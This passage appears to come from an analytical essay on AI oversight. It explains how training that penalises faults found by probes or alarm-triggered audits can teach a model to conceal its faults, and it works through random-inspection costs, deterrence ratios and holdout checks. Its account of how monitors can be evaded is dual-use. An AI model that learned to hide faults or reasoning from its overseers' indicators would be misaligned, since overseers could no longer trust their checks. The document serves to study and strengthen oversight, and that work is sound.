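Training that penalizes a system for faults found by inspection can also damage the signs that the overseer relies on. If training rewards a low probe score, the model can lower its score by having fewer faults or by representing its faults in a way that the probe misses. A drop in alarms may therefore only mean that the probe has become less sensitive.

OpenAI keeps its models' visible reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning could learn to leave the suspicious part out. This doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, since other parts of training may also change it.

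Training can make an indicator less reliable even if no reward depends directly on its score. Suppose the company inspects only tasks that raise an alarm and trains the agent by penalizing the faults it confirms. A fault that triggers the indicator then has an 80% chance of being penalized, while a fault that doesn't trigger it has none, so training will favour faults the indicator misses. Low indicator scores avoid audits just as low model ratings did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

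Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, chosen after the solver and auditor models have finished. An auditor that never flags anything then can't hide the solver's errors completely. They point out that a chance of exposure isn't enough unless the penalty is large compared with the gain.

Suppose the company randomly inspects 5% of the coding agent's tasks that raise no alarm. Over 10,000 tasks, this adds 487 inspections and stops about 24 more sound tasks, at a total cost of 730. It also catches between one and two faults, which saves 160. Counting only the faults it catches, the policy loses 570. But it recovers that loss if it also prevents training from producing six more concealed faults that never trigger the indicator.

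However, the deterrent is weak at that rate. A fault that never triggers the indicator has a 4% chance of being caught, while the inspection wrongly flags 0.25% of sound tasks that raise no alarm. To deter misbehavior, the penalty gap must therefore be about 27 times the gain from it. Inspecting 20% of the tasks that raise no alarm would lower this to about 7 times but cost four times as much.

Random review reduces the advantage of avoiding the indicator but does not eliminate it, because faults that trigger an alarm are still much more likely to be inspected. The company could eliminate this advantage by training only on the results of inspections chosen at random from all tasks. It would still inspect after alarms, but only to decide whether to stop the current task. Faults of a given kind would then be equally likely to be penalized, whether or not they triggered the indicator.

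This protects the indicator but not the inspection, since training still favours the 20% of faults that the inspection misses. The company therefore needs at least one check whose results never enter training, such as a slow specialist review of a few tasks. Even then, if the company trained several versions of the agent and kept the one that looked best in the review, it would again select for faults that the review misses, though more slowly.
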